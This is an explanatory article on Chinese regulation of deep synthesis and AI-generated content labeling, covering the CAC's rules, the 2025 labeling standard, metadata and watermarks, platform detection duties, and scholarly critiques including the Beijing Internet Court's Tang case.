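# Chinese Legal Scholarship on Deep Synthesis and AI Content Labeling

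## The rules and the scholars who study them

Deep synthesis (深度合成) is the Chinese regulatory term for using generative algorithms to make or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Since January 2023, companies that offer deep synthesis services to the public in China have had to label their output. Since September 2025, more detailed rules have spread the work of labeling across AI companies, app stores, social media platforms and users. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, has led the regulation. Chinese lawyers and policy researchers have written a good deal about the rules, both to criticize them and, through the regulator's own channels, to explain them.

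### From deepfakes to deep synthesis

A deepfake (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery") is synthetic media that falsely appears to be an authentic depiction of a real person or event. Deep synthesis is a much wider category. Article 23 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), known in English as the Deep Synthesis Provisions, lists six families of technique, including question-and-answer dialogue, text-to-speech, music generation, image restoration and three-dimensional reconstruction. A chatbot's answer to a homework question and a scratched wedding photograph repaired by software both count as deep synthesis. So does a video that puts a politician's face on an actor's body, but it is a deepfake only if it appears authentic.

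Regulators started with the narrow problem of deepfakes. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) dates public concern to February 2019, when an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used the word "deepfake" in a press Q&A, *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019). The Communist Party's Central Committee also used it in December 2020, when it called for rules on the technology.

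The neutral term came from industry. In May 2020 the Tencent Research Institute, the in-house think tank of the company behind WeChat, published a report that dismissed "deepfake" as an unscientific name for AI-generated content in general and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. According to Sheehan, the phrase had never appeared in Chinese state media before then. By January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft. How it got there is unknown. Sheehan writes that Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may simply have picked up a term already in circulation. The term would also have appealed to officials because the draft permitted chatbots and voice assistants on conditions, and "deepfake" would have implied that they were all forgeries. The CAC's note on the draft, which DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022)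 reproduces in Chinese, cites the Party's call for rules on deepfakes and then sets out the aim of promoting lawful and reasonable use of deep synthesis.

The regulation may have been broader than Tencent wanted. Tencent's report promoted many harmless uses of the technology, and the regulation also covered those, including text generation and image enhancement. Sheehan thinks the report may have contributed to that breadth, though the CAC may have planned a wide scope anyway.

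### How the duty to label grew

The duty to label predates the term "deep synthesis." In August 2019 the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) responded to the outcry in November with the *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), the audio-video provisions. Article 11 requires services and their users to put a conspicuous label on "non-authentic" audio or video that they make or spread with deep learning, virtual reality or similar technology. Under Article 12, a service that finds such material without a label must stop transmitting it and may resume only after labeling it. The provisions cover only sound and video, and they do not define "non-authentic" or describe a conspicuous label.

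Two years later, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the algorithm recommendation provisions, extended distributors' labeling duty to other media. These provisions mostly govern feeds and rankings, but Article 9 requires a recommendation service that discovers unlabeled algorithm-generated information to label it before passing it on. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, wrote in February 2026 that the 2021 provisions were the first to require labels at the dissemination stage; his article appears in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. They were the first to do so for synthetic content in general, but Article 12 of the 2019 provisions already required such labels for audio and video.

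The Deep Synthesis Provisions put the main duty on the provider, a company that offers the public a service for generating or altering content. Article 16 requires providers to add a mark that does not interfere with use to everything their service generates or edits. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where a listed service might confuse or mislead the public. The list covers chat and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic and imitated voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates content or significantly changes it. For services outside the list, providers need only offer a labeling function and tell users that they may use it. Article 18 bans anyone from removing, altering or hiding these marks by technical means.

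Comparing the final text with the January 2022 draft, which DigiChina translated, suggests what the CAC reconsidered. The draft did not ban removing labels. It specified where the label should go in each medium, such as in a text's source note or as a spoken explanation in an audio file, and it required labels on output from the listed services even if confusion was unlikely. It also required marks that let providers recognize and trace their own output. The final text requires a label only where confusion is likely, says only that it must be in "a reasonable position", and drops the language on tracing. Placement rules for each medium and traceable marks both returned in 2025, so the draft is a better guide to the CAC's later policy than the rule it adopted in 2022.

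The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023 and added very little on labeling. Article 12 requires providers of generative AI services to label images, video and other output in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which removed any doubt that the newer tools fell under the older rule. It was still unclear what a label should look like. According to Akin Gump's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), a national standards committee made a first attempt that same month with a draft practice guide that proposed a wording and a minimum size for on-screen notices, and it allowed three days for comments.

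The present system consists of two documents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法* (2025), the Labeling Measures, sets out who must label, check and declare. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), the labeling standard (GB 45438-2025), specifies how to make the labels. The CAC released both drafts on 14 September 2024, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. The final versions took effect on 1 September 2025. Both documents distinguish an explicit label, which users can readily see or hear, from an implicit label, a technical mark in a file's data that users do not readily notice.

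The Labeling Measures require providers to add explicit labels where Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions calls for them, and to put an implicit label in the metadata (descriptive information stored in the file) of the content they generate. Providers may supply a version without the explicit label if the user asks, provided that the user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check its labeling materials before listing it. Platforms where people publish and spread content must check each file for the implicit label. They must tell the public that the content is AI-generated if they find the label, that it may be if they find only a user's declaration, and that it is suspected to be if they find only other traces of AI. Users who publish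 AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labeling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

The newer documents did not replace the older ones. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a 2026 study by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes the Measures and the standard as implementing rules for the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and notes that the 2019 provisions still apply to audio and video that the Measures do not fully cover. The Measures use the newer term "AI-generated synthetic content", which means any information made with AI, and mention "deep synthesis" only in cross-references. Articles 4 and 5 of the Measures define the provider's two labeling duties by referring to Articles 17 and 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, respectively.

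### Why legal rank matters

In Chinese legislation, statutes rank above the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, which rank above departmental rules. Ministries issue these rules, which are still binding legislation. Normative documents rank below them. They are administrative documents of general application that agencies use to spell out how existing law is to work.

| Instrument | In force since | Form of issue | Rank |
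|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-video provisions | 1 January 2020 | Notice | Probably a normative document |
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | 1 March 2022 | Order No. 9 | Departmental rule |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | 10 January 2023 | Order No. 12 | Departmental rule |
| Interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Order No. 15 | Departmental rule |
| Labeling Measures | 1 September 2025 | Notice | Normative document |
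| Labeling standard | 1 September 2025 | National standard | Mandatory technical standard |

A document's title doesn't show whether it is a departmental rule or a normative document, since both kinds include "provisions" (规定) and "measures" (办法). The form of issue is a better guide. Ministers signed the Deep Synthesis Provisions as a numbered order, whereas four agencies sent the Labeling Measures to their local offices as a notice. The CAC called the Labeling Measures a normative document in its press questions and answers of March 2025, and Yu's 2026 article describes a "1+1+N" structure of one normative document, one mandatory standard and a number of practice guides. The rank of the 2019 provisions is less certain. The CAC's note on the 2022 draft lists them among "departmental rules and normative documents" without separating the two, so their entry in the table is based only on the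 form of issue.

Because the Measures rank lower, they depend in practice on the rules above them. They contain no penalties, and Article 13 refers violations to existing laws, regulations and departmental rules. This changes little for providers, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions already oblige them to label. For users, the Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers to tell some of them that they may add a label, whereas Article 10 of the Measures requires everyone who publishes AI-generated content to declare it. The 2019 provisions had imposed a similar duty for audio and video, but the duty for text and still images first appears in the Measures. The CAC describes the Measures as refining existing requirements, which is accurate for the provider's duties but rather inaccurate for the user's.

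The standard is a technical document meant to support the Labeling Measures and other relevant law, according to its introduction. But it is mandatory, and Article 11 of the Measures requires service providers to meet mandatory national standards when they label content. Companies have to consult the standard to find out how large a label must be.

### Who writes about labeling, and from where

Academic criticism of the rules appears mainly in law journals. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* ("Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations") is a fair example. Its abstract describes the labeling duty as a useful attempt to improve AI governance, but lists what it sees as drafting flaws in the Labeling Measures: overlapping duty-bearers, inconsistent standards of performance and missing rules on remedies. Other articles propose a larger role for labeling. The abstract of *人工智能生成内容标识制度的逻辑更新与制度优化* ("Logical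 Updating and Institutional Optimisation of Artificial Intelligence Generated Content Labeling System") argues that labeling should be the core of AI content governance. It proposes mandatory labels that show the content's quality, its source and who is responsible for it, which is more than any Chinese rule requires.

Universities also publish reports and shorter comments, which tend to be more technical and more international in outlook. Fudan University, for example, published *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (2026) by Li Wenlong, a research professor at Zhejiang University's law school. Li compares four ways of authenticating AI content and observes that regulators now mostly combine two of them, metadata and digital watermarks (signals embedded in the content itself).

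When a Chinese agency issues a significant rule, specialists publish short articles that explain and commend it. These "expert interpretations" (专家解读) have no close equivalent in most Western legal systems. Zou (2025), in *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* ("Putting Digital Labels on AI-Generated Synthetic Content"), praises the Measures for giving each participant a precise role and for a leap from "principle-based rule of law" to "technical rule of law". Zou Xiaoxiang heads an institute at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies. In Huanqiu's companion piece, *以内容标识化解治理困境,筑牢“人工智能+”行动安全底座*, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology presents labeling as a safety foundation for the wider use of AI. That academy is a think tank under the industry ministry, one of the four agencies that issued the Measures. Both pieces credit the CAC's WeChat account.

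Experts have also helped shape the rules. The CAC's note on the draft Deep Synthesis Provisions describes a series of seminars at which legal and technical specialists from universities and research institutes discussed the text's structure, main mechanisms and specific content. Yu's article on the labeling system, in the Geopolitechs translation, describes experts and scholars as deeply involved in drafting and validation, with specialists in law, technology and standardization contributing opinions. According to Sheehan, the CAC has limited legal and technical expertise of its own, so it may consult more than a hundred people on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to draft passages.

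Neither Yu nor the CAC's note names the experts. Some scholars advertise their advisory role, but many readers of a given commentary cannot tell whether its author helped write the rule it discusses. Nothing in the pieces by Zou and Li Qiangzhi indicates that they did. Still, such commentary is best read as good evidence of what the regulator was trying to do, but weak evidence that the rule does it. The distinction between expert and official can also be unclear. OCPL attributes the phrase about moving from principle-based to technical rule of law to "officials", but Zou used it in an expert interpretation.

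The two literatures contradict each other on who owes which duty. Zou finds the roles precisely divided, while the criticism in the journal abstract is that they overlap. The text of the Labeling Measures partly supports that criticism. Article 2 uses a single term, "service provider", for every company it covers, and the later articles distinguish companies that generate content from those that spread it only by describing what they do. A company that runs both an image generator and a video platform is a service provider in both roles, and has to work out article by article which duties apply to which part of its business.

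## What AI providers must label, and whether metadata is enough

### When a label is due

Providers must add an implicit label to every file they generate. They must add an explicit label only if the service is on the list in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions and its output may confuse or mislead the public. Under the labeling standard's definitions, a company that offers its model to the public through a programming interface is also a provider.

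The list ends with a catch-all item and so excludes very little, which leaves the condition about confusion as the main limit. OCPL points out that none of the rules defines confusion. An annex to the standard adds text-to-image, text-to-video and music services to the typical cases, but again only where they may confuse the public. The CAC was inconsistent about the condition in its press answers of March 2025. In one reply it told providers to put explicit labels on generated text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes, with no condition attached, and in another it quoted the condition.

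A cautious company will therefore label everything, and the large ones may be doing so. The CAC's Yu Yonghe gives preliminary figures for the first four months in the article that Geopolitechs translated. Doubao, DeepSeek, Qianwen, Wenxin and other major services had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content but supplied only a little over a billion labeled files. Presumably the rest was output, much of it chatbot text, that people read on screen and never downloaded.

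An explicit label may be the only label on AI-generated text, because the CAC does not require implicit labels inside text itself, citing technical difficulty and cost. Article 4 of the Measures also lets a provider put the explicit label in the interface, beside the text. But if the service lets users download, copy or export the text, the exported file must contain its own explicit label.

### One image, labeled

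Suppose a service generates a picture 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 pixels high, realistic enough to pass for a photograph. Under section 5.2 of the standard, the explicit label must be legible text on an edge or in a corner. It must include "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", together with "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesized) or both, so "AI生成" is enough. The text must be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side:

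0.05 × 1,080 = 54 pixels

An earlier proposal, the 2023 draft practice guide, was much less demanding. As Akin Gump summarized it, the draft asked for text at least 20 pixels high or a notice covering at least 0.3% of the screen. Twenty pixels is less than 2% of this picture's height and would be a smaller share of a larger image. The standard's percentage rule avoids that problem, but it produces large labels. The standard's example of an image label uses eight characters, "人工智能生成合成". If each character is about as wide as it is tall, the notice is roughly 432 pixels wide, more than a fifth of the picture's width, so an illustrator might understandably want a copy without it.

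The implicit label goes into the file's metadata. Annex E of the standard prescribes an extra field that has "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name and contains a string of seven entries. In the table below, the Label value follows from the standard's rules, and the long code is the standard's example. The other values are invented.

| Entry | Content | Value for the new image |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether the content is (1), may be (2) or is suspected to be (3) AI-generated | 1 |
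| ContentProducer | Provider's name or code | ExampleAI (invented) |
| ProduceID | Provider's unique number for the content | IMG-000123 (invented) |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the provider | e862483430d978cbf828b8b24296ef9328d843a0 |
| ContentPropagator | Platform's name or code | ExampleAI (invented) |
| PropagateID | Platform's unique number for the content | IMG-000123 (invented) |
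| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform | Empty (invented) |

The provider's details appear twice because no platform has handled the image yet, and the standard requires the provider to enter the same values in both pairs of entries. A platform that later publishes the image enters its own name and number. Each file may contain only one such label, and according to Yu it records only the provider and the latest platform, because a full history would take more resources to transmit, store and process.

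It also omits the user, so anyone trying to find out who made the image has to take the content number to the provider. The provider must verify its users' identities under Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions and keep logs under Article 16.

The values should consist mainly of single-byte characters, which rules out most Chinese company names, so a code is the practical choice. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted rules for such codes on 14 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*. The committee adopted a guide to writing the label into image files on 28 August, four days before the duty took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*. The guide covers JPEG,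 PNG, GIF, TIFF, WebP and HEIF files.

Such guides are only advisory. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that the prefix "GB" marks a mandatory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one, and suggests that mandatory standards can matter more to compliance staff in practice than the law they support.

Other media have their own explicit labels. A video needs text of the same relative height in its opening frames for at least two seconds. Text can carry a small "AI" corner mark, which Yu compares to the "TM" sign on trademarks. Audio can carry either a spoken notice at normal speed ("AI生成" takes about two seconds to say) or a brief short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". The standard defines an explicit label as one that users can clearly perceive, but few listeners know Morse code, so a listener may well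 perceive the rhythm without knowing what it means.

### Output without a visible label

Under Article 9 of the Measures, a user can ask for output without the explicit label. The user need not give a reason, and the provider may refuse. To grant the request, the provider must have a suitable user agreement and keep logs for six months, including a record of who received the content. Article 9 exempts only the explicit label, so the implicit one stays in the file.

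In its press answers, the CAC describes the exception as a response to the needs of industry and adds that the user must declare the content as AI-generated and explicitly label it before publishing. On this view, the label only has to be there when the content reaches the public. Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions ranks above the Measures and contains no such exception, but the two are easier to reconcile if Article 17 is about misleading the public, since a picture delivered to one customer hasn't misled the public yet.

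In practice, the exception moves the duty to label from companies, whose software can add a label automatically, to users, who have to remember to do it and some of whom have reasons not to. The logs are only a partial safeguard, because if a misleading picture surfaces in the seventh month, the provider may have lawfully deleted the record of who received it.

According to OCPL, ByteDance, the company behind Douyin, handles unlabeled output differently across its services. Its short-video service Dramart directs users to an option without the visible mark and explains the legal requirements there. Dreamina, its image and video generator, marks output for free users but not for paying subscribers. Seedance 2.0, a service for overseas users that does not have to follow the Chinese rules, leaves the mark off by default.

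The Measures do not regulate the price of unmarked output, so a paid tier is not in itself a violation. But Article 9 requires a user's request, and it is debatable whether buying a subscription counts as one. Providers have a commercial reason to offer such a tier, since the visible mark advertises the company on free output and the company can charge for output without it. How much providers earn this way is unknown, and OCPL calls the question speculative.

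### Metadata or watermarks

When the explicit label is missing, metadata is often the only remaining sign that an image came from AI. It is a weak sign because software can copy or convert the image without keeping the metadata, often unintentionally. OCPL calls this layer of the system fragile. A digital watermark is part of the pixels or sound, so it generally survives more handling than metadata does.

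Chinese rules nevertheless leave watermarks optional. Article 5 says only that providers "are encouraged" to add them, according to the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The standard permits watermarks, and an annex states that the standard sets no requirements for them.

Yu says that most platforms could not manage watermarking. In the Geopolitechs translation, he accepts that the industry regards it as robust but says it demands more technical skill than many small and medium-sized sites have. The CAC therefore chose explicit labels and metadata, with reserved entries for companies that want more protection. Yu's explanation has some merit, because any program that knows the format can read a metadata field, while a watermark generally needs a detector built for the method that produced it. *UniMark* (2025), which presents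 an open-source toolkit for visible marks and hidden watermarks, also describes the existing tools as fragmented.

Still, the argument is about small platforms, and large companies generate most of the content. The CAC could have required watermarks from the largest providers and left small sites to read metadata. Yu's article does not discuss that option, though it lists watermarking among the techniques the regulator intends to develop.

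The reserved entries can help detect changes to a label, but not its removal. The standard's sample code is made by signing the metadata with a hash algorithm, which turns data into a short fingerprint. If the provider protects the signature with a secret key, a checker can tell that someone has altered the label. Removing the whole label also removes the signature, so this check no longer works.

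Watermarks have problems too. OCPL notes that processing can damage them. Detection may also be uneven. *Who Gets Flagged?* (2026) argues that a watermark's behavior varies with the content, and finds that neither the Chinese nor the EU rules require tests of detection across languages, types of cultural content or demographic groups. It recommends that developers report error rates for each language before deployment. The gap matters less in China for now because China only encourages watermarks, but mandatory watermarks without such tests would probably be detected more reliably in some people's work than in others'.

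Li Wenlong's comparison of authentication techniques covers metadata, watermarks, and two methods that do not depend on a mark in the file. Post hoc pattern detection looks for statistical traces of AI in the content. It can be tried on anything, but it can miss AI-generated content or flag human work. Retrieval-based detection compares the content with content the provider generated earlier. This can work after a label has disappeared, but only if the provider kept the output and lets others search it. China only loosely fits Li's description of regulators combining metadata with watermarks, because it requires just one of the two. The Measures and the standard do not mention retrieval.

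Zhang Ben and Li Mengqi (2026), in *生成式人工智能的双轨标识监管与制度完善* ("Dual-Track Labeling Regulation and Institutional Refinement for Generative Artificial Intelligence"), accept metadata as the basis of the system and want to improve it. In their abstract, they criticize fragmented formats, conflicts between proprietary and open standards, and national standards that lag behind new technology. They propose a universal "AI_Content_ID" field tied to provenance records on a blockchain. They also propose revising standards faster, with regulatory sandboxes and unannounced inspections to keep the rules current.

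However, the English abstract describes the existing system inaccurately. It says the standard has "tamper-resistant implicit watermarks" that contain timestamps and data trails. The standard requires no watermark and has no entry for a timestamp. Its security entries are optional, and its data trail covers only one provider and one platform. The Chinese abstract mentions only explicit and implicit labels. Anyone relying on the English version would think China had already adopted the stronger system that the CAC decided not to require.

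Some of the criticism may also be out of date. The journal received the article in June 2025 and the revised version on 14 August, two weeks before TC260 adopted its image guide. The standard already requires the same seven entries for every kind of file, so much of the common format exists within China. Li Wenlong's call for cooperation across borders and platforms addresses the lack of agreement with foreign and proprietary systems. The blockchain proposal would make an identifier easier to verify, but a file that loses its metadata also loses the identifier.

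### What a label is for

How much a lost label matters depends on the label's purpose, and Chinese scholars disagree about what that purpose is. Officially, labels are mainly meant to warn people. In its answers to the press, the CAC describes helping users recognize false information, and Article 17's condition about confusion fits that aim. Li Qiangzhi (2025) adds a commercial reason, arguing that people who cannot tell what is real will instinctively resist AI content, so openness about its origin helps the industry.

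Yu cites a survey that TC260's secretariat conducted one month after the rules took effect. In it, 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought labels worked as a warning and helped them identify AI content. This is decent evidence that people see the labels, but not evidence of whether they now fall for fewer fakes. Warnings about origin are also limited because they apply to accurate chatbot summaries but not to lies typed by hand.

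Zhang Linghan and Jia Siyao (2024) propose mandatory quality labels, which they call a "quality spectrum". In their abstract, they argue that the old ways of sorting user-generated content have failed, and that developers and providers know more than users about what their systems produce. They conclude that these companies should disclose the quality of the information and correct what is false. Such labels would be hard to assign, because a provider would have to judge an answer's reliability before anyone had checked it. If a system could reliably detect its own false answers, it would be better to correct them than to label them.

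The 2025 standard also uses a scale, with values of 1, 2 and 3, but it grades how certain it is that the content came from AI, so a perfectly accurate image still gets a 1. Zhang Linghan, who has contributed to China's consultations on AI regulation, still welcomed the Measures in *Leading international practices in labeling AI-generated content*. Zhang expects labels to move gradually from a formal check of origin to an evaluation of whether content is reliable enough, which would bring them closer to a quality label.

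Copyright scholars, by contrast, want a label to show how a work was made. *论著作权法中人工智能生成作品的区分义务* (2025) ("On the Identification Obligation of AI-Generated Works in Copyright Law"), from the China University of Political Science and Law, finds the usual reasons for labeling, such as information security and harm to cultural markets, too broad to support a duty in copyright law. According to its abstract, a copyright duty should reveal the creative process, correct distorted incentives and keep transactions fair. Someone who buys a portrait believing it was painted by hand has an interest in knowing that software made it, even if nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

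In the abstract of *由ChatGPT窥探智能时代我国著作权法坚守与变革*, Huang Xijiang (2024) argues that sufficiently original AI output should count as a work with the user as its author, but that it should be protected in litigation only if it has been marked. Under such a rule, an honest user would benefit from labeling.

Sun Haochen (2026) gives the fullest theory in *輸出透明度:AI創造力的法律監管路徑* ("Output Transparency"). Sun, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argues that human creativity depends on intention, emotional expression and control over the process, all of which AI lacks. Because human and AI works can look alike, Sun argues that the law should require disclosure of their origin. Sun proposes mandatory labels, visible or machine-readable, with exceptions for private use. Authors who claim copyright in work based on AI output would also have to explain how and how much they changed it.

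The proposal does not really depend on Sun's contestable view of machine creativity, since someone who thinks AI can be creative may still want to know whether a person wrote a novel. Sun's complaint that existing labeling laws often target only technology companies and overlook concealment by users is less convincing for China, where Article 10 of the Measures requires users to declare AI content when they publish it. The incentives are a harder problem. Huang would reward users for marking their work, but the explanation Sun proposes could reduce the part of the work that copyright protects. Sun acknowledges that some creators already hide their use of AI to obtain protection as human authors.

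The current label would not settle such a claim, because it identifies the company that generated an image but doesn't record who wrote the prompt or how many hours that person may have spent repainting the result. The 2025 copyright article proposes separate administrative and civil duties that work together, and *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* likewise separates the label's regulatory function from its role in allocating private liability. A provider's software can fulfil the administrative duty automatically, but the author has to supply an honest account of who contributed what.

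## How unlabeled content is detected and the rules enforced

### What a platform has to check

Suppose a user posts the AI-generated picture from the earlier example on a social media platform. Article 6 of the Labeling Measures requires the platform to first check the file's metadata for an implicit label. If the label is there, no further check is needed. If it is missing, the platform checks whether the user declared the picture as AI-generated and, if not, whether it detects signs of AI itself. Each outcome has a different public notice and metadata value.

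| What the platform finds | What its notice tells the public | Label value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that marks the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but a declaration from the user | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | No notice | None |

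In the first three cases, the platform also adds its own entries to the metadata. It must also remind users to declare AI content.

This order has some odd results. A user who declares AI use gets a weaker notice than a metadata field would produce. A picture with "AI生成" printed in its corner is only "suspected" AI content if the metadata is missing and the user declares nothing. Giving the printed label less weight makes some sense because anyone can add those characters to a real photograph, but anyone with the right software can also write a false metadata field.

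The third row matters because a screenshot can remove the metadata, but commentators disagree about whether platforms have to look for traces of AI at all. Zilan Qian of OCPL writes that platforms must actively detect all three categories of content. Yu Yonghe of the CAC, in the article that Geopolitechs translated, writes that the system does not make detection mandatory, to take account of what platforms are able to recognize.

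The text of Article 6 mostly supports Yu. Qian is right that platforms must check the metadata, and there is no exception for small ones. Under the third step, a platform must post a notice if it has "detected" (检测到) a visible label or other traces. But the Measures contain no general duty to search for them, and they neither require platforms to run a detector nor set a standard for its accuracy.

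Read literally, this rule gives platforms an incentive not to look for unlabeled content. The 2021 algorithm recommendation provisions create the same incentive, because their labeling duty also begins only when a service discovers such content.

In practice, regulators still push platforms to look for unlabeled AI content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that Beijing's authorities told platforms to upgrade their review systems, and that Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and others strengthened their detection of manipulated faces and cloned voices. TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that RedNote (Xiaohongshu) announced in February 2026 that it would label undeclared AI content it detected and restrict its distribution. A large platform that relied on the exact wording of Article 6 would probably get into trouble before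 long. How well it has to detect such content is less clear. Qian mentions a practice guide on detection, but it isn't binding and Qian finds it vague.

The CAC has also made declarations harder to skip. Since 14 June 2026, people who upload short videos have had to choose one of six content tags, including "contains AI-generated content". Zhang Xiaowen (2026), in *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on the state-run site China.com.cn, describes this as a move from punishing violations afterwards to blocking them in advance, since platforms do not distribute videos that lack the required label. Because uploaders still choose the tag themselves, the requirement stops them from forgetting to declare AI content but does much less to prevent false declarations.

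### The case of Tang's muted account

Detectors miss some AI-generated content and flag some human work as AI-generated. Qian cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but 55% when AI had edited only part of a real image. Qian also describes RedNote and Weibo users who complain that platforms flagged text they wrote themselves, and digital artists who livestream their drawing to prove the work is their own.

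The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model cases on AI, includes one such complaint that reached court. A user surnamed Tang had posted an answer of a little over 200 characters. It said that a job may not pay much but can change how people see things, and advised readers to learn to drive during their freest holiday because they would rarely have that much time once they started work. The platform classed the answer as unlabeled AI content, hid it and muted Tang's account for a day. After appealing to the platform without success, Tang sued for breach of contract, denying any use of AI and asking the court to cancel both sanctions and have the record of the violation deleted.

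*原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (上游新闻, 2026), a reprint of a state television report, describes the platform's defense. The platform said that a machine had identified the text as AI-generated and that a human reviewer had confirmed it. It also argued that it did not have to explain how they had reached that conclusion, because doing so would touch on technical secrets and the logic of its algorithm.

The court accepted part of the platform's position. It reasoned that users should label AI content honestly as a matter of good faith, and that the platform had published a notice requiring them to do so. That notice was part of the service agreement, so the platform was entitled to check Tang's post and act on what it found.

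The outcome then depended on who had to prove what. The court said a user in Tang's position should normally produce some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts, original files or source data. But people type short answers straight into a box, leaving no drafts, so the court found it unreasonable to demand them. The platform controlled the detection tool and had made the decision, so the court required it to prove its finding or reasonably explain it.

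The platform did neither. It submitted its algorithm's official filing record, but the court could not confirm that the record was related to the dispute. Its human reviewers had looked for "very obvious" signs of human emotion, a test the court considered unscientific and unconvincing. Tang's practical advice about driving lessons probably could not have passed it. The court held that the platform had punished Tang without a factual basis and breached its contract, and ordered it to restore the answer and delete the record of the punishment. The platform appealed but then withdrew, which left the judgment in force.

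The ruling shifts the burden only for text written on the spot, so a novelist or an illustrator would still be wise to keep drafts and layered files. The platform has to give only a "moderate" explanation, and the court did not define "moderate." One of its judges, Gao Ya, told state television that users should be able to understand the explanation and that a platform cannot refuse to give one simply by citing trade secrets. The case also rests on contract law. The court published it nine days after the Labeling Measures took effect, so the dispute almost certainly began before then.

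The Measures would have helped Tang only slightly. For suspected AI content, Article 6 calls for a notice and doesn't mention hiding posts or muting accounts, which were sanctions under the platform's own rules. But the Measures give authors no procedure for contesting a notice. The closest provision is a clause in Article 10 that forbids harming others' rights through "improper" labeling, and it seems to be aimed at abuse rather than detector errors.

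The court's vice-president, Zhao Changxin, advised platforms to consult the public on their rules, give reasons for sanctions and review appeals promptly. The court also recommended graduated sanctions, starting with a warning. The advice is sensible, but it does not bind platforms, and few people will sue over being muted for a day.

### Who should carry the burden

According to its abstract, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, in the Beijing Institute of Technology's journal, criticizes overlapping duties and missing remedies. To fix these problems, it calls for clear limits on each party's duty and principles for handling wrong labels, though the abstract does not specify those principles. It also suggests exceptions as the technology changes.

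Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), a working group at Renmin University's law school, conclude in *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that detection technology has not reached the certainty the law requires, and that courts could hardly adopt its results as findings. They would give affected people a right to object to an identification. If the two sides could not agree, a court would decide and the platform would have to follow its ruling. A platform at fault for a mistaken identification would also pay compensation.

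The first part of the proposal would turn the outcome of Tang's case into a general procedure. The compensation rule is harder to apply because it depends on what counts as fault. If everyone knows that detectors are unreliable, a platform that mutes people based only on a detector's result looks careless. But Article 6 requires platforms to post "suspected" notices, so it would be strange to make a platform pay compensation for doing only that. The group does not distinguish between muting people and posting a notice, though its proposal would work better if it did.

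Yang and colleagues also want disclosure to cover how someone used AI, not only whether they did. They would divide the duties according to what each party can most easily find out, so a provider would be responsible for a file's origin and a user for later edits.

Zhang Ben and Li Mengqi object to how the current rules divide duties among model developers, platforms and users. According to their English abstract, developers don't have to build in the means of labeling, platforms must check metadata, which strains small companies, and all users have the same duty whatever the risk. They would require developers to preset implicit labeling in their models. Platforms would concentrate on visible labels and on notice-and-takedown, acting once somebody reports a problem. Ordinary users would have light duties, but people who publish professional material, such as legal analysis, would have to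 verify its metadata.

In press answers published with the Labeling Measures in March 2025, the CAC responds to concerns about cost by saying that it chose metadata, text symbols and audio rhythms to reduce the burden on platforms, and that it gave companies about six months to adapt. Yu adds that combining users' declarations with the traces platforms happen to identify is a low-cost alternative to compulsory detection.

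Neither side gives figures for what compliance costs. Reading a standard metadata field is surely cheaper than running a detector on every upload, so the CAC has the stronger argument about platforms, at least until someone shows that small sites can't manage it. A more basic problem with notice-and-takedown is that viewers who think a fake video is real have no reason to report it, and the label is supposed to protect those viewers.

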